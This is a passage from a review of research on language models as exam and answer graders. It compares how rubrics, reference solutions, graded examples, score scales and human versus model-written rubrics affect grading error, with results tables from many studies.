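With the new sentence in the prompt, removing the breakdown of points increased the error of all five models tested, though only negligibly for one. If the conflict were the main cause, the errors should have fallen, because the new sentence had less to contradict. The error of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 13.52 to 19.94. With the default role, removing the breakdown had changed the five models' errors by at most 0.85 points. On the second exam, two of the five got clearly worse without the breakdown and the others hardly changed.

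The researchers suggest that the breakdown may keep a judge's score close to the sum of the individual items. Removing the breakdown did not fully remove the conflict, because the rubric table was still in the prompt. Still, the result shows that part of a prompt can seem redundant with one set of instructions and matter a good deal with another.

The missing output may also have contributed. A judge that sees only the code has no direct evidence that the code ran, so if it interprets the third sentence cautiously, it could withhold credit from nearly every student. The researchers did not test this.

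The commercial models became stricter but continued to grade. GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. On the second exam, the three sentences reduced the error of seven of the 17 open models. Most of these had been marking far too high, so the added strictness cancelled part of the error, much as a reference solution does. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 11.12 to 5.58.

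Marking one row of the rubric at a time did not solve the problem for three of the four models tested. Training on human marks worked better. The researchers trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams and tested them on other students' answers. On the first exam, errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points. Harsh instructions raised the trained models' error by at most 0.32 points on either exam. Like Wang and colleagues' exam scorer, these models seem to have depended less on the prompt.

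### Rubrics in three other courses

Three other studies did remove the rubric, but each left different material in the prompt:

| Course | Stayed in the prompt | Changed between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Linux commands | Question, course material, maximum mark | The rubric, and possibly the correct answer |
| Bioinformatics | Question, correct answer | The rubric or the graded examples |
| Proofs by induction | Question, five graded examples | The rubric, and the form of the judge's answer |

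In the Linux study, three instructors marked 1,200 answers to questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points each. Four recent models marked the same answers with and without the rubric. The figures are points per question:

| Judge | MAE, no rubric | MAE, with rubric | Bias, no rubric | Bias, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.144 | 0.100 | −0.057 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.165 | 0.124 | −0.070 | −0.039 |
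| GLM 5 | 0.170 | 0.126 | −0.093 | −0.051 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.184 | 0.132 | −0.070 | −0.016 |

Every judge did better with the rubric version, but even the best judge's grades differed from the instructors' much more than the instructors' grades differed from each other (0.028 points).

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubric. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues write that they added the rubric and a correct answer together, but both prompts they print include a slot for the correct answer. If that slot was filled in both, the improvement came from the rubric and a new instruction to compare the student's answer with the correct one. If it was filled in only one, the effects of the rubric and the correct answer cannot be separated. The instructors also marked with this rubric, which may account for part of the improvement.

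All four judges gave higher marks with the rubric, whereas the reference solutions in the KAUST exams lowered marks. The rubric probably raised marks because it lists alternative correct commands. Many Linux tasks have several valid answers, and a judge given more of them is less likely to reject an unfamiliar one.

The researchers conclude that the quality of the rubric matters more than the choice of model, but they only compared grading with and without a rubric, and did not test rubrics of different quality. Adding the rubric reduced the mean absolute error by 0.041 to 0.052 points. The difference in error between the best and worst models was 0.040 points without the rubric and 0.032 with it. The rubric therefore had a slightly larger effect than the choice among these four models, which are all fairly strong.

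The rubric's benefit also varied with the type of question. On basic tasks such as copying and moving files, GPT 5.2's agreement with the instructors rose from 0.753 without the rubric to 0.872 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the most advanced tasks, such as managing background processes, agreement was 0.820 either way.

In the bioinformatics course, teaching assistants marked 670 answers to 36 questions. The rubric has one to four criteria per question, and the six judges decided whether each answer met them. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* reports that the judges were too generous when given only graded examples, stricter when given only the rubric, and in between when given both. The share of correct decisions was similar in all three versions of the prompt, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

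A judge's strictness can change without affecting its accuracy if one kind of error replaces another. Suppose a judge gets 12 of 100 decisions wrong. If it wrongly withholds credit ten times and wrongly gives it twice, it is too strict. If the numbers are reversed, it is too generous, but its accuracy is 88% either way. In a course where most answers are good, students would probably notice the strict judge's errors more.

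Adding two graded examples per question in the KAUST study had a different effect, bringing the average mark closer to the human average in all four comparisons, whether the judge had been too strict or too generous. On the second exam, for instance, Qwen3-Coder-30B's bias fell from +10.44 to +4.56. The scores in these examples came from the best Gemini judge on each exam, so the other judges may have learned from them how strictly to mark.

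The bioinformatics study did not test a prompt with neither the rubric nor the examples, so its results don't show how much either would help a judge that has only the question and the correct answer. The rubric may also look better than it would on new answers, because the teaching assistants revised it after comparing GPT-4o's marks with their own on the same 670 answers. They reworded criteria that caused systematic disagreements, but made only one round of changes, partly to avoid fitting the rubric too closely to these answers.

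The third study, *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, includes a test on proofs by induction, in which students prove a statement for a first case and then show that each case implies the next. The rubric has seven items, such as proving the first case and stating the assumption for the next step. GPT-4o graded answers to four questions with and without this rubric. The table gives the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 100:

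| Question | No rubric | With rubric | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.38 | 16.72 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 15.91 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 16.30 | 14.91 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 17.60 | 13.67 | below 0.001 |

The rubric reduced the error significantly on two of the four questions. Both versions of the prompt included the five marked proofs most similar to the one being graded, so GPT-4o could infer much of the grading standard without a rubric. The gain might be larger for an examiner who has no marked proofs. Neither version included a reference solution, so the test cannot show whether a rubric still helps when the prompt has a reference solution.

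The rubric version also changed GPT-4o's task. Instead of choosing a single number from 0 to 100, it made seven yes-or-no decisions, and the researchers calculated the score from them. The marked examples showed which items each proof had earned instead of a grade. Any of these changes could have reduced the error, even if the wording of the rubric added little. The human marks came from the same seven items, so a score calculated from those items was also more likely to match them.

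The result for question 3 is fairly weak, because a p-value of 0.03 would not be significant after a standard correction for running four tests. The result for question 4 would still be significant, so most of the evidence that the rubric version helped comes from that question.

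## How detailed a rubric needs to be

Detailed rubrics take time to write, and the extra detail does not always make a judge more accurate. In *Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024), adding marking criteria to the reference answer mostly improved the scoring of answers about operating systems, but made it worse on the Mohler dataset, a widely used set of short computer science answers.

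### Opposite results in one paper

The six operating systems questions come from an undergraduate course at City University of Hong Kong. Forty students answered each one, and three teaching assistants marked every answer. Many questions have several parts. In one, worth 19 points, students run a scheduling program on three jobs under two policies, report the response and turnaround times, and explain what changes when the jobs arrive in a different order. The criteria award 6.5 points for the correct times under each policy and 3 points for each of two explanations.

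The Mohler questions are much simpler. One is about the role of a prototype program in problem solving, and its reference answer is a single sentence. The table gives the MAE for the six questions the paper reports from each set. The operating systems questions are worth different numbers of points, while the Mohler questions are all marked out of 5.

| Operating systems question | Reference only | Reference and criteria | Mohler question | Reference only | Reference and criteria |
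|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.97 | 4.51 | 1.1 | 0.78 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.7 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 5.45 | 4.78 | 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 10.90 | 9.62 | 4.2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 9.22 | 10.55 | 11.7 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The criteria lowered the error on four of the six operating systems questions and raised it on five of the six Mohler questions. On Mohler question 1.1, the correlation with the human marks fell from 0.69 to 0.03.

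Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. They argue that the judge needed detailed criteria for the operating systems questions because it could not answer them itself, whereas it could already grade the Mohler answers and the criteria only restricted it. But the judge had the reference answer in every case, so it never had to find the answer itself. The number of parts in a question seems a better explanation. A reference answer with four parts doesn't show how many points each part is worth. This matters less for a one-sentence answer, which has few parts to divide the points among.

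The two sets also differ in who wrote the criteria. Teaching assistants wrote them for the operating systems questions, but the Mohler dataset has none, so a language model wrote them from the reference answer and a sample of marked student answers. The better of the paper's two generation methods beat the teaching assistants' criteria on all six operating systems questions, but there the model started from the teaching assistants' criteria. For the Mohler questions, it had to divide up the marks itself, and it was not good at dividing up marks. For the scheduling question, it kept the four original criteria, which already add up to 19 points, and added five more worth up to 16. A similar mistake on a question worth 5 points could easily distort the marks.

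Another possible cause is how the human graders marked the answers. The teaching assistants used the same criteria that the judge later received, so the judge's criteria matched how they had divided the points. The Mohler graders probably marked more loosely (one gave an answer to the prototype question a 5 and the other gave it a 3), and criteria written afterwards may not match what either of them had in mind. Testing hand-written criteria on the Mohler questions would help separate these explanations.

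### Criteria and examples for school questions

*Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models* (Frohn, Burleigh and Chen, 2025) varied the detail in the grading prompt while keeping the questions and human scores the same. The study used ten algebra and ten English questions for high school students, with 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers to each question. Eleven models marked every answer right or wrong with each of three prompts. The first prompt contained only the question, the second added scoring criteria, and the third also included examples of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers later repeated the test with four newer models.

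The criteria improved agreement with the human scores, but the examples did not always improve it further. Some models marked some questions very well without any criteria. The models were most accurate on questions that call for a short, narrow answer.

The three human judges had used the most detailed rubric, including the examples, so the model's prompt could have helped simply by giving it their standard. But if that were the main cause, the examples would probably have helped more reliably than they did. Frohn and colleagues suggest that how much the examples help depends on the question.

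### Notes aimed at the judge's mistakes

Extra detail can also explain how to apply a criterion. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, tested such guidance on three mechanics questions from university exams. Students described their reasoning in words, and the rubric for each question had three items, each worth one point or nothing. The main judge, GPT-4o, received no reference answer or graded examples.

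The short rubric was essentially the one the human graders used. A longer version added an instructor's notes on the phrases and formulas that should earn each point. For two of the questions, the researchers then read the answers on which GPT-4o had disagreed with both human graders and wrote new notes to prevent those mistakes. The table shows how often GPT-4o's three decisions on an answer matched neither grader's.

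| Rubric | Water slide, 96 answers | Ball and spring, 83 answers | Collision, 77 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.9% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| With the instructor's notes | 14.6% | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| With notes aimed at GPT-4o's mistakes | Not tested | 9.6% | 18.2% |

The prompts with notes also included an instruction for GPT-4o to compare the answer with each item explicitly. This instruction changed the results by less than four percentage points wherever the researchers tested it separately.

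In the spring question, a compressed spring launches a ball upwards, and students have to find its speed at a certain height. To earn one of the points, they must include both gravitational and elastic potential energy. GPT-4o withheld this point from some students who had left out the final elastic energy, although the spring has relaxed by then and stores none. The researchers added a note stating that "the final elastic potential energy is zero" and that students can leave it out. For the collision question, where students combine two velocity components with Pythagoras' theorem, one of the new notes reads in full: "Just saying 'put them together' does not satisfy this rubric."

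With the new notes, GPT-4o disagreed with both graders on 8 answers to the spring question, down from 18. It then agreed with each grader on about 80% of the answers, while the two graders agreed with each other on 72.3%. But the researchers tested the notes on the same answers they had read before writing them, so the improvement would probably be smaller for a new class.

Part of the gain may also come from correcting the rubric. One item had required an expression similar to a particular formula for the gravitational energy. The new version is broader as well as more detailed, and accepts any sign that the student adjusted the height, including a description in words.

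Chen and Wan conclude that both too little and too much explanation lower accuracy. Their evidence against too much explanation is the collision question, where the instructor's notes raised disagreement from 19.5% to 29.9%. They suspect that the notes emphasised certain expressions so strongly that GPT-4o became less likely to accept equivalent ones. This resembles the over-anchoring in the KAUST exams, where a judge penalised harmless differences from the reference solution.

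Adding three notes about GPT-4o's mistakes to the instructor's long notes lowered disagreement only to 27.3%. Replacing the long notes with four short ones lowered it to 18.2%, so the choice of notes seems to have mattered more than their number.

The harm from the longer notes is uncertain, however, because the 19.5% for the short rubric came from an unusually good run. In five more runs with that rubric, disagreement averaged 27%, close to the result of the single run with the instructor's notes. With the four short notes, disagreement averaged 19.6% over five runs and varied less.

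### Shorter descriptions of each mark

Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* that a more concise mark scheme worked better. Their scheme is a scale from 0 to 5 that applies to any proof, and they went through four versions of it. The descriptions in the first version overlapped, so they wrote a longer second version that distinguished major from minor errors and included examples. The third version cut each description to one strength and one limitation, which they report improved grading. They simplified the scheme again for the final evaluation, in which a proof earns 3 for a "correct approach with significant errors or gaps".

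GPT-4o had an easier task in this test than most judges do. It received the question and a human marker's written feedback, but not the student's proof, and had to turn the feedback into a mark. A short general scale may be enough for this, since the marker had already found the errors. A judge that reads the proof itself also has to work out how much of a full proof the student has completed, and on ProofBench a detailed marking scheme for each problem helped with that.

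The wording of the feedback also had a large effect. Changing "correctly identifies" to "proves" could raise the mark for the same proof from 0 to 5. The third mark scheme may therefore have worked better because its descriptions were clearer, not because they were shorter.

Human markers may not agree closely enough for more detailed descriptions to help. Two experts gave the same mark to only 32.3% of the 65 solutions and were within one point on 72.3%. Similar disagreement may explain why, in the study by Yamauchi and colleagues, describing only the lowest and highest scores was enough for chat answers.

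### Detailed prompts and strictness

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten language-model judges mark answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, and gave every judge the correct answers. The base prompt asked only for a verdict, the short prompt added instructions and four examples, and the long prompt had detailed marking principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. The detailed prompts rarely affected accuracy but made the judges less lenient.

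The 28.9-point drop in leniency is easy to misread, because the paper defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. The drop from 81.3% to 52.4% does not mean that judges accepted 28.9% fewer answers. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors shows what changed. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
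|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

With the long prompt, judges accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many correct ones. These changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy, but they would matter to a developer who uses the verdicts to compare models, since a stricter judge lowers the scores of models whose answers are correct but unusual.

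The averages also hide differences between judges. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.7% with the long prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 97.4% to 93.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved slightly, from 93.7% to 94.7%, and almost all its errors still came from accepting wrong answers.

The long prompt probably made judges stricter because it tells them to fail a response with a critical reasoning error, even if the final answer looks plausible. The researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of their 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it, and settled the remaining 47 answers by hand. Only a third of the combinations used the long prompt, so some of the "correct" answers that judges rejected when using it may have had real flaws in their reasoning.

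Detail helped more when the same models rated sentences for toxicity. The long prompt for this task described every point on the scale and gave more examples. Compared with the base prompt, it lowered the average error from 0.68 to 0.50 on a seven-point scale. For sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is), the error fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The human raters agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so their standard for toxicity was probably harder to infer without guidance. The examples came from sentences that people had already rated, so they showed that standard directly.

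### The number of score levels

The number of levels in a rubric is a separate choice from the amount of detail, since a rubric can describe two grades at length or give ten grades a word each. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), the judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, was less accurate when it had more labels to choose from. It graded student answers to science questions from SciEntsBank, a dataset with three versions of its human labels, which use two, three or five categories. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the rubric for the labels.

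The judge agreed with the human label on 76% of answers (kappa 0.51) when there were two labels, correct and incorrect, and on 57% (kappa 0.34) when there were five. Chance agreement is less likely with five labels, but that cannot explain the fall in kappa, which already corrects for chance.

The five labels describe kinds of answer rather than levels of quality: correct, partially correct, contradicting the reference, irrelevant, and not addressing the subject at all. A judge that mistakes a contradictory answer for an irrelevant one makes an error under the five-label scheme but not under the two-label scheme, where both count as incorrect. The result therefore shows that finer distinctions are harder to make, but it doesn't show how a five-point scale would compare with a pass/fail decision.

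The judge was also less consistent with five labels. Deng and colleagues ran it ten times on each answer and kept a verdict only if enough of the runs agreed. At the strictest threshold, they kept verdicts on 85.6% of the answers with two labels, with an accuracy of 81.1%, but on only 54% with five labels, with an accuracy of 64.1%. An examiner who used five labels and marked the uncertain cases by hand would therefore have to mark almost half of the answers.

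Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the opposite for numerical ratings. When their judges rated toxicity and sentiment from 0 to 100, the average error was 0.43 after conversion to a seven-point scale, compared with 0.51 when they used whole numbers from 1 to 7. The finer scale probably helped because the human score for each sentence was the average of 10 or 15 people's ratings, so it could be 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers cannot give. If the human averages were spread evenly, rounding alone would give even a perfect judge an average error of about 0.25 points. A finer scale would not have this benefit for an examiner whose official marks are whole numbers.

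The meaning of the numbers also matters. A scale from −3 to 3 has as many levels as one from 1 to 7, but its average error was higher, at 0.58, and judges rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suggest that this is because zero sounds neutral, although on this scale it is supposed to mean moderately toxic. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

### Applying a long rubric in one step or several

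A judge may overlook parts of a long rubric when it has to produce a score in one step. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits grading into two steps. One science rubric in the paper gives 3 points for a valid conclusion and two ways to improve an experiment. The first step records whether the conclusion is valid and lists the improvements the student suggested. The second step assigns the score based on this record, the rubric and the original answer.

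The researchers tested the method on 6,656 school answers, including 1,785 essays of about 350 words scored from 1 to 6. The judges were GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The method improved weighted kappa over one-step scoring in most cases. It helped most with complex rubrics that cover several dimensions, and the relative gains were especially large for smaller models. Both conditions used the same rubric, so a sound, detailed rubric may sometimes fail because the judge does not apply all of it.

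Scoring each part of an answer separately is less dependable than giving one overall score. *GenAI-Enhanced Automated Scoring of Scientific Explanation Open-Ended Responses Using Learning Progression Rubrics* (2026) compares a holistic rubric, which gives a scientific explanation one overall score, with an analytic rubric, which scores its components separately. In preliminary results for one question, the holistic rubric with graded examples reached a weighted kappa above 0.65, while results with the analytic rubric varied from one component to another.

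In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) also favour keeping the rubric whole. They compared five grading methods on tasks without a reference answer, using five language models and four sets of expert-marked answers. Giving the judge a single rubric reduced the normalised mean absolute error most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. Dividing the rubric into separate criteria consistently worked less well, though a list of items sometimes helped small models or tasks with many criteria. The study compared ways of applying a rubric, not amounts of detail, so it is not evidence for shorter rubrics, despite the report's title.

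The results from Dev and colleagues and from *AutoSCORE* are compatible if the judge needs to consider the whole answer before scoring it. The second step in *AutoSCORE* still includes the full answer and rubric, so the judge can correct a mistake in the list or account for how one part affects another. A judge that scores each criterion separately is less able to do this and may give credit for steps that depend on an earlier error, as some judges did on Trojan-Bench.

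## Rubrics written by people and rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric for every question takes people a lot of time, so many developers have the judge write its own. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written itself, and with one written by people. The judges were correct far more often with the human-written rubrics.

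### The same judges with three rubrics

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers to requests about general topics, programming, science, safety and other subjects. The researchers took the pairs, and the human verdicts on which answer was better, from existing datasets. They kept only difficult pairs. In many of these, the worse answer looks better because it is longer, more neatly formatted or more confident.

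For each request, two annotators each independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs on which the judge's choice matched the human verdict.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
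| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven judges | 50.4 | 56.2 | 82.6 |

Replacing self-written rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 26 points on average (the paper's headline figure is 27). Every judge, including the strongest, gained between 22 and 29 points.

The gain is probably much smaller on ordinary answers. Without a rubric, two of these judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had chosen pairs that mislead judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, so even perfect rubrics could not have added 26 points.

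That result also shows that a model can grade worse with a rubric it wrote itself than with no rubric. A survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), cites a similar loss on JudgeBench, where simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### What the model-written rubrics missed

One request in RubricBench reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It doesn't give an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a figure.

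| | Human rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Main criteria | The answer notices that the rate is missing, asks for it and doesn't guess | The calculation is correct for the assumed rate |
| Answer that asks for the rate | Accepted | Rejected, because it has no figure |
| Answer that assumes 3% | Rejected | Accepted |

The model-written rubric checked only the arithmetic and did not require the answer to point out that the question cannot be answered as it stands. Another user asked for code to convert database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so, while the model-written rubric required particular programming libraries that the user had not mentioned.

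Model-written rubrics that take a request at face value work worst when the right response is to refuse. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% of the time with human ones. In one example, the model's rubric rewarded an answer for supplying the explicit details the user had asked for.

Longer rubrics did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics and found that the generated rubrics contained only 26 to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The researchers call these criteria hallucinated, although some may be sensible ones that the annotators left out.

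GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it was given 32 generated rubrics instead of four. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human-written criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

### Bad rubrics and bad application

A judge can reach the wrong verdict because the rubric omits or misstates what matters, or because the judge misapplies a correct rubric. Zhang and colleagues separated these two failures on 100 of the pairs by having people and Gemini each grade with both kinds of rubric.

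| Grader | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching from the human rubric to Gemini's lowered the people's accuracy by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. With the human rubric, Gemini was 9 points less accurate than the people. That gap is the best estimate here of how much accuracy a judge loses by misapplying a good rubric, though it is rough because the test had only 100 pairs. Still, the quality of the rubric clearly mattered more than who applied it.

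On the full benchmark, the seven judges were wrong on 15 to 27% of the pairs even when they used rubrics written by people. Misapplying the rubrics does not explain all of these errors, since people using the same rubrics also disagreed with 8% of the verdicts in the smaller test.

The paper describes several errors in applying rubrics. In one, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that an answer lacked this, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Another example seems to show a fault in the rubric instead. Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, and the judge had to invent a reason to prefer one. The paper doesn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

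Two other studies measured misapplication more directly by giving judges one criterion at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 2,458 cases from research reports and coding sessions by AI agents. The highest balanced accuracy for a judge was 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding sessions. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people. Llama 3.1 8B was close to chance on the reports, at 51.6%.

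*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences on criteria that come from user instructions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on easy cases and 56.0% on hard ones, where other judges had disagreed. OpenAI's o3 reached 84.8% on the hard cases, but this figure overstates its accuracy because the researchers kept only the labels on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole rubric. If a judge grades 90% of criteria correctly and its errors are independent, it applies a five-item rubric without a mistake only 59% of the time. But many of these mistakes would not change which answer wins.

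### Borrowing from rubrics for similar questions

A model might write better rubrics if it could see those that people wrote for similar questions. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

The paper first compares general rubrics with specific ones. Judges from the Qwen family were best at telling a physician's answer from a bad one when they used criteria written for the particular question, and did less well with criteria shared by many questions. General criteria often led to ties because both answers met them. But the test favoured specific rubrics, since a model had written each bad answer to satisfy the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer could be accurate and clear but still fail to address the patient's problem.

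Dhole and Agichtein then had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 questions. A judge scored one answer to each question twice, once with the model's rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores and the average score.

| Examples in the rubric-writing prompt | Correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Rubrics for 20 random questions | 0.466 | 0.397 |
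| Rubrics for 20 similar questions | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| The same, without reasoning first | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 1.000 | 0.366 |

Rubrics for similar questions helped, but they account for only part of the total gain of 0.119. Random examples contributed 0.040, choosing similar questions added 0.029, and turning off the model's reasoning added the remaining 0.050.

Misused negative points may explain the very low average score with rubrics written without examples. The judge adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, so criteria with negative points should describe bad behaviour. One of the questions comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. In the rubric that Qwen wrote for it without examples, all five negative criteria describe good behaviour. For instance, an answer loses four points if it "does not downplay the urgency".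 If the judge applied this rubric literally, an ideal answer would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. In the rubric written with similar examples, only one of the 12 criteria has this fault.

Similar examples also reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed, from 56% to 41%, but they led to more repetition. The new rubric for the woman in labour awards points for advising a transfer to a hospital and deducts points for not advising it, so it counts the same advice twice.

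### Choosing the criteria that matter

When a model can write hundreds of criteria, choosing which ones to use may be harder than writing them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied this problem in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, using legal reviews of the documents behind mergers and other business deals. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents in several ways, such as clause by clause or by following one company through all the files. The searches produced 336 to 478 possible criteria for each of four test tasks, and together these covered 88% of the criteria in the experts' rubrics.

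When the researchers ranked the criteria without using the experts' rubric, the top 60 covered only 35% of it. When they used that rubric to guide the selection, 60 criteria covered the full 88%. The researchers conclude that models can find the right criteria but selecting them is the bottleneck.

The ranking method probably caused much of this gap. It ranked criteria highest when they closely resembled others on the list, so the top 60 were likely to repeat each other. Two methods in which a language model chose the criteria also scored lower than the unfiltered list on a combined measure of coverage and relevance. But a single request to GPT-5.6 Sol for a rubric, with no separate selection step, covered 78% of the experts' criteria, averaged over three types of task. The same model also judged which criteria matched the experts' ones, and no one checked its judgments by hand.

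Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence that selection matters. They had GPT-OSS-120B compare preferred and rejected answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and write criteria that separated them. From about 36,600 pairs, their system then learned which of roughly 1,000 criteria to use for a given request and how much weight each should have. The same model then judged the RubricBench pairs:

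| Rubric | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Self-written | 59.0% |
| Learned criteria, all with equal weight | 64.3% |
| General criteria with learned selection and weights | 73.5% |
| Learned criteria, selection and weights | 82.8% |
| Human | 83.1% |

The learned rubrics were almost as accurate as the human ones, but only with the learned weights. Even criteria produced by asking what makes a good response worked fairly well once the system had learned when to apply them and how much to weight them. So the self-written rubrics seem to have failed largely because they did not reflect which criteria people cared about most.

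### Rubrics derived from reference solutions

When a judge writes its own rubric, as when it writes its own reference answer, the result is limited by what the judge knows. A correct solution gives a model a better basis for a rubric. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro derive rubrics for olympiad problems from solutions posted on a mathematics forum.

The system groups the solutions to a problem by method and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. It then breaks a reference solution from that group into its main steps and divides seven points among them to create a rubric. Finally, it looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and applies the rubric.

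The researchers tested it on model-written proofs from the 2025 competitions, for which MathArena publishes human marks, and on proofs of 90 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists, which they marked themselves. The table gives the MAE in points out of seven.

| What the judge received | MathArena | IMO shortlists |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Proof and reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
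| Also a derived rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Also a derived rubric, with more points for harder steps | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Also a derived rubric, based on results proved along the way | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Without a rubric, Gemini graded MathArena proofs less accurately than if it had given every proof the average mark, which would have had an error of about 1.87. A fourth kind of rubric, which combined the last two, did worse than either.

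Most of the improvement was in partial credit. Given only the proof, Gemini almost never gave a mark below 3, even to proofs that made no progress. Adding the reference solution lowered some of these marks but, as on ProofBench, helped less than a rubric. With the derived rubrics, Gemini could mostly separate proofs that made no real progress from those that made some. All the versions recognised complete proofs fairly well.

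The rubric versions also had an extra step for analysing the solution, so the rubric may not account for the whole gain. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, because averaging repeated marks from the simpler versions did not consistently improve their results.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge's verdict can often be predicted from the rubric alone, even though the judge is supposed to compare the answer with the rubric. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge answers to HealthBench questions one criterion at a time, and trained a small classifier to predict its yes-or-no verdicts using only the text of the criterion. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88%, where chance is 50%. It also beat chance on rubrics for research questions.

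This could happen even if the judge read the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose half the criteria ask for clear language, which 90% of answers have, and the other half ask for the exact dose of a drug, which only 10% of answers give. A classifier could predict "yes" for the first kind and "no" for the second and be right 90% of the time, even if the judge never made a mistake. Testing whether rubric text predicts careful human verdicts equally well would help to show whether the judge is biased or the criteria just differ in difficulty.

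The researchers acknowledge this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one answer to meet a criterion and one to violate it. The judge gave the correct verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Random guessing would be correct on both in 25% of pairs. Because the criterion was the same for both answers, its difficulty cannot explain this poor result, though some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

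In the second test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. This is weaker evidence, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If one version requires recommending a drug and the other requires advising against it, an answer that never mentions the drug meets neither. In most cases, the judge did mark the answer as meeting neither version.

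Together, the tests suggest that Qwen2.5-7B is a poor judge of medical answers. They provide little evidence about stronger judges. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the best judges were about as accurate as people on single criteria.

### Whether the human labels favour human rubrics

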